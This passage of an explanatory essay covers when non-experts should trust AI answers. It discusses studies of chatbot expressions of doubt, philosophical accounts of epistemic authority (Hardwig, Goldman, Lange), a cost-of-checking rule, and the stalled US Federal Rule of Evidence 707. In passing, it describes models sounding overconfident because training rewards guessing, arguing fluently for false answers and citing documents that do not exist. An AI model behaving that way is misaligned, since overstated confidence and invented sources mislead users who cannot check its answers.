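Accountability may help professionals, since they usually have to answer for their decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids, and accepted fewer wrong recommendations, when researchers held them accountable for accuracy. But an accountable doctor still needs a reason to doubt a particular answer. To measure how well professional knowledge protects people, researchers would have to give physicians right or wrong advice at random, on cases inside and outside their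 speciality. They would then compare how often the physicians abandon a correct diagnosis.

### Saying "I am not sure"

An obvious remedy is for the adviser to express doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, 179 people read answers from the same models, reworded to begin "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The explanations were long, short or missing.

The wording strongly affected people's confidence for every model and both types of question. Confidence was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "somewhat sure" and highest after "sure". People took doubt into account when the answers expressed it, which contradicts the idea that they believe whatever a chatbot writes.

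Longer explanations still raised people's confidence, so a cautious opening may help less when a long, persuasive explanation follows it.

Expressing doubt also has a drawback, because readers may reject right answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and readers accept 90% of confident answers and 50% of doubtful ones.

| When the AI expresses doubt | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
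| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 63 | 27 |
| Always | 35 | 15 |
| On 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 14 of the 70 right ones | 57 | 17 |

Always expressing doubt stops people from accepting 12 wrong answers, but also 28 right ones. Expressing doubt mainly when the answer is wrong stops them from accepting about 10 wrong answers and only about 6 right ones. Expressing doubt is therefore far more useful when it depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

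Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings for which the two had matched. In those ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation using existing ratings, nobody used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would learn to trust such a chatbot's expressions of doubt or begin to ignore them.

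The method also can't help when the model is internally confident of a popular myth. The matching phrase would then be "I am sure", which would make the mistake more convincing.

Better judgements about the AI did not lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions, because participants could recognize a doubtful answer but usually didn't know a better one. They had to choose an option even when they doubted the model's, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

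Steyvers and colleagues tested advice that expressed doubt, but did not let people abstain on those questions. Marcoccia and colleagues let people abstain, but the advice they showed almost never expressed doubt. A fairer test of the remedy would pair an AI that says "I am not sure" when its confidence is low with a reader who is free to say "I don't know". The reader could then benefit from the warning by abstaining, even without a better answer.

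## How can a non-expert decide when to trust a machine's answer?

Someone who needs an expert usually can't check the expert's reasons, because checking them takes knowledge they lack. Philosophers were working on this problem long before people asked chatbots for medical advice.

### Depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it oneself. A patient who has never read a clinical trial can have good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons for prescribing a drug. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

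On this view, the patient doesn't have to assess the evidence about the drug, but she needs some reason to think her doctor has the evidence and skill to answer this particular question. The excellent reasons people had to trust Linus Pauling about chemical bonds were of little use for deciding whether to trust him about cancer.

### Should an authority's judgement replace one's own?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further than Hardwig. In her view, called preemptionism, a person who recognizes an authority should let the authority's judgement replace their own reasons rather than add to them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains the main argument, which is based on track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, any weight you give to your own opinion is likely to make you less accurate.

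Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of questions and a patient on 60%. If the patient always defers, she is right 90 times out of 100. If she follows her own opinion on 20 of the 100 questions because she feels strongly about them, and is no more accurate on those than on the rest, she is right only 84 times.

But this assumes that the doctor is just as reliable on those 20 questions. If the doctor were right on only 40% of them, the patient would get four more right by using her own judgement. The main difficulty with preemptionism is that a patient who has set aside her own reasons may be unable to tell on which questions the doctor is less reliable. A physician who let MYCIN's recommendation replace their own reasoning about cholera would have no reason to ask about fluids.

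Preemptionists can reply that authority is always limited to a domain, and that people may keep any evidence about the authority itself. The physician could set aside their own opinion about the infection and still ask whether the program covers cholera. This reply is good when something other than the answer, such as a manual, shows where the domain ends, but much weaker when the only clue is that the answer looks wrong, because the physician can notice this only by using the reasons they were supposed to set aside.

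Lange thinks these problems are worse with AI. Many systems give no reasons that a user could examine, and they don't hesitate or show self-doubt as a person might. He therefore proposes that people treat a reliable system's output as strong evidence to combine with their own. They should defer to it by default, but withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

- the question is outside the system's validated domain;
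- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is easy to abuse, since almost anyone with a strong opinion can think of something the authority may have overlooked. A user who invokes it too often, like the clinician who sees broken legs everywhere, will do worse than one who always defers. The condition about the domain is safer, but the user has to know what the system's domain is.

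### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the related problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are also available for a language model, but some are much weaker evidence than they are for a person.

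Novices often can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but Goldman thought they might notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. He also warned that a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. This warning matters far more with a language model, which can argue fluently for nearly anything, including a false answer it has just given. The useful parts of its argument are the ones a novice can check, such as a sum or a quotation from a named document. If a cited document doesn't exist, the user has a reason to doubt the answer, even without knowing anything about the subject.

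Agreement between experts is evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman expressed this using Bayes' rule. In terms of odds,

odds after agreement = odds before × P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. The same applies to a language model that repeats another model's answers, including its mistakes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If a second model always gives the same answer as the first, their agreement leaves that chance at 60%.

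| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that the first is right, given agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errs independently | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Shares many of the first model's errors | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so two models may well have learned the same popular myth. In that case, their agreement is weak evidence. Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In each of the first two rows, it would lower the chance that the first model is right to about 27%. When three chatbots gave three different meanings for "PGGB", anyone who asked all three would have known that at least two were wrong.

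A doctor's licence is an appraisal by other experts, and the closest equivalent for a model is an evaluation independent of its developer. Researchers at Michigan found Epic's first sepsis model much less accurate than Epic had reported. A model can also pass a medical licensing exam, but the pass means less than it does for a person. Someone who passes has usually spent years in hospitals and learned much that the exam doesn't cover. Examiners rely on this, and nobody has shown that a model with the same score has the same skills the exam doesn't test.

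A conflict of interest can give a novice reason to discount an expert, such as a chemist whose campaign is partly funded by vitamin makers. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest because they work without social or economic pressure. This may be true of a program that reads X-rays, but the companies that build chatbots are under economic pressure, and they choose what to reward in training. If they reward guessing, the model will sound too sure about every subject. A novice who knows this can trust the model less overall but can't tell which answers to reject.

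Goldman thought a track record might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the calculation of an eclipse, but can look up at the predicted time and see whether it happens. A language model's record can be far longer than any person's, because testers can ask the model thousands of questions in a day. However, the record applies only to the kinds of questions the testers asked. It may also not apply to the next version, since a developer can change the model without changing its name.

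A user's own experience with a chatbot is a misleading sample of its answers. People can most easily check answers about subjects they know or facts they can look up. Widely published facts are also the ones a model is most likely to have learned, so its record on the answers a user has checked will tend to be better than on the obscure questions for which the user most needs help. The sample is usually small, too. If a chatbot gets 20 out of 20 randomly chosen questions right, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

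### Can a machine be an authority?

Hardwig and Goldman were writing about people. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority, a question Rico Hauswald takes up in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). The answer depends largely on what makes someone an authority. Lange describes a group of theories that require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. Hauswald's functional view instead requires an authority to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and some AI systems may already meet that standard.

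Lange argues that AI systems obviously serve as authorities, so theories that require an authority to have beliefs must be mistaken. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds such a theory, because they can reply that people merely treat these systems as authorities, just as people treated Pauling as an authority on cancer.

Some critics object that a machine can't be held accountable for what it tells people. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that if language models can't take responsibility or be held accountable, they can't be epistemic authorities either. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that the usual explanation of why scientists may rely on each other doesn't cover AI tools whose workings nobody can follow. Scientists who can't check each other's work have to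 trust each other, and philosophers generally think such trust is possible only between people who can be held accountable. Each of Hardwig's 99 physicists meets that condition, but such an AI tool doesn't.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the person who knows. It denies that highly accurate predictions alone could oblige people to rely on an AI system, and concludes that such systems can't have genuine expertise.

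Much of this debate is about wording and makes little difference to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. It is reasonable to believe a thermometer's reading even though a thermometer has no beliefs or responsibilities. Accountability still has some practical value as evidence, though. Klein's weather forecasters and engineers resist questions outside their competence partly because they face consequences for their mistakes. Roy Meadow had to defend his testimony before a disciplinary panel. A language model cannot lose a professional licence, so a user has one less reason to expect it to decline questions outside its competence. Its developer may worry about its reputation or lawsuits, but that is a reason to prevent damaging errors in general, and the developer isn't present when the model answers.

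It is also unclear how to define a machine's domain. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, in which someone is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time. A chatbot could therefore be an authority on income tax for most people but not for a tax accountant. But "income tax" may not be the right description of its domain. The name of a subject roughly describes what a human expert knows, because someone who learns the difficult parts of tax law has normally learned the easy parts first. Language models don't learn in that order, and even the wording of a question can determine whether a model invents an answer.

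A product's name is no better a guide to its field. Epic's sepsis model, for example, was in practice much better at recognizing sepsis that doctors were already treating than at finding new cases. The most defensible definition of a machine's field is the kinds of questions on which someone has tested the current version and found it reliable. An OECD-style domain of applicability for a toxicity model comes close to this. A general chatbot would have many small fields, with large untested areas between them.

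Lange accepts that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and doctors can question odd results. He thinks some specialized systems in finance and engineering also come close. If people applied his condition about domains strictly, they would have to withhold trust from a chatbot on almost everything, including the capital of France. That would waste effort when a mistake does no harm. Whether to trust an untested answer should also depend on what happens if it is wrong.

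### When is an answer worth checking?

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of checking it. If a check always catches a wrong answer in time, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their taxes. A wrong answer would lead to a £100 penalty, and an accountant charges £20 to check the answer. If the chatbot is right on 90% of tax questions, the expected loss from not checking is 0.1 × £100 = £10, so the check isn't worth £20. But if the question is about renting out a house abroad, and the chatbot is right on only 40% of questions like that, the expected loss is 0.6 × £100 = £60, so the check is worth paying for.

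Both calculations use the same chatbot, loss and cost. They differ only in the class of questions used to estimate *p*. The 90% figure may be an accurate average over all tax questions, but it is the wrong value of *p* for this one.

The 100-question example, where 90% of answers are right overall but only 40% are right outside the domain, shows how much this matters over many questions. The totals below assume the same loss and cost.

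| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Everything | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Only the 10 out-of-domain questions | £200 | £400 | £600 |
| Questions flagged by an imperfect detector | £340 | £480 | £820 |

The detector in the last row flags 80% of out-of-domain questions and 10% of the others. More than half of its flags are false alarms, but it still saves £180 compared with checking nothing.

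Most users have no detector and can't be sure whether a question is in domain, but they can decide whether to check an answer without being sure. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 80%. If the chatbot is right on 95.6% of in-domain questions and 40% of the others, *p* falls below 80% once the chance that the question is out of domain exceeds about 28%. A user can therefore have good reason to check an answer even if they think the chatbot can probably handle the question.

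Checks can also miss errors. A check that catches only a share *d* of wrong answers is worthwhile when *d*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. Asking a second chatbot might take £1 worth of time and catch 30% of errors. Even for an ordinary tax question, this would save £3 on average, so it would be worth doing. For the house abroad, it would save £18 on average but leave an expected loss of £42, so the accountant would still be worth paying.

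A user who can't check an answer can still decline to act on it. If acting on a right answer would gain £30 and acting on a wrong one would lose £100, acting pays on average only when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is above about 77%.

The rule's weak point is the estimate of *p*. People who judge it by how sure an answer sounds will check too rarely, like the participants in the film experiments, who were far more confident than accurate. The model's record on similar questions would give a better estimate, but a private user seldom has that record. An organization that uses a system every day can collect it, and a court can require it from the party relying on a machine.

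### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Jurors are non-experts who have to reach a decision, and they can't check a machine's answer by asking a second chatbot. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that an expert's methods are reliable, including any AI the expert relied on, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party presents a machine's conclusion without an expert. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

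In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for public comment. The committee voted 8–1, with the Department of Justice against, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the published draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness would have to meet Rule 702's standards if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

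The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the draft rule after public comments. The revised draft covers "a product of artificial intelligence". The party offering it must show that it is as helpful and reliable as Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be. Ordinarily, an expert must explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side must also receive reasonable notice.

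The committee's explanatory note comes close to defining a machine's domain of competence. It warns of "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its builders did not intend. It asks judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. If a facial recognition program has been tested only on clear passport photographs, its overall accuracy would not justify using it on a dark, blurred frame from a security camera. Judges should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, which is Goldman's appraisal by other experts.

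Supporters of the rule say it would close a loophole. The American College of Trial Lawyers argues that AI outputs often work like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this." The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already do without experts, especially in criminal cases.

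Opponents doubt that the problem is common enough to need a rule. One witness, whose testimony is in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026), searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert. The search covered only generative AI, so it doesn't contradict the groups that were concerned about other tools. It may also have missed some attempts, because many rulings on evidence never appear in published cases.

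There is wider agreement that the original wording was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, "machine-generated evidence" includes a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that the rule could make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others objected that the cost of hiring technical experts would favour wealthy parties, or that lawyers would use the rule to cause delay.

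Changing the term to "artificial intelligence" may not solve the problem of scope. The new draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Both MYCIN and a spreadsheet that runs the painkiller formula fit that definition. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, experts advising the committee had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

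Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert. Requiring one every time would be simple and would give the other side someone to question. But an expert who can describe a system's design may still be unable to explain a particular output. A large, independent test on similar cases would show how often such outputs are right. The committee compromised by expecting an expert in most cases but allowing exceptions. Where nobody can explain how a system reached its result, an expert could describe its training and use validation studies to show that it has a low error rate.

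Even under the new draft, a party could use an expert to satisfy the judge and then present the machine's output to the jury without an expert. The committee recognizes that jurors would then hear a conclusion that nobody can cross-examine. It suggests that judges consider instructing jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a general warning may not do much, because it gives jurors no way to tell a reliable output from an unreliable one, and they could apply it to every output or to none.

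On 7 May 2026 the committee put the rule on hold and decided to consult technical experts first. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Without the rule, a lawyer who wants to keep a chatbot's conclusion from the jury has to rely on rules written for other kinds of evidence.
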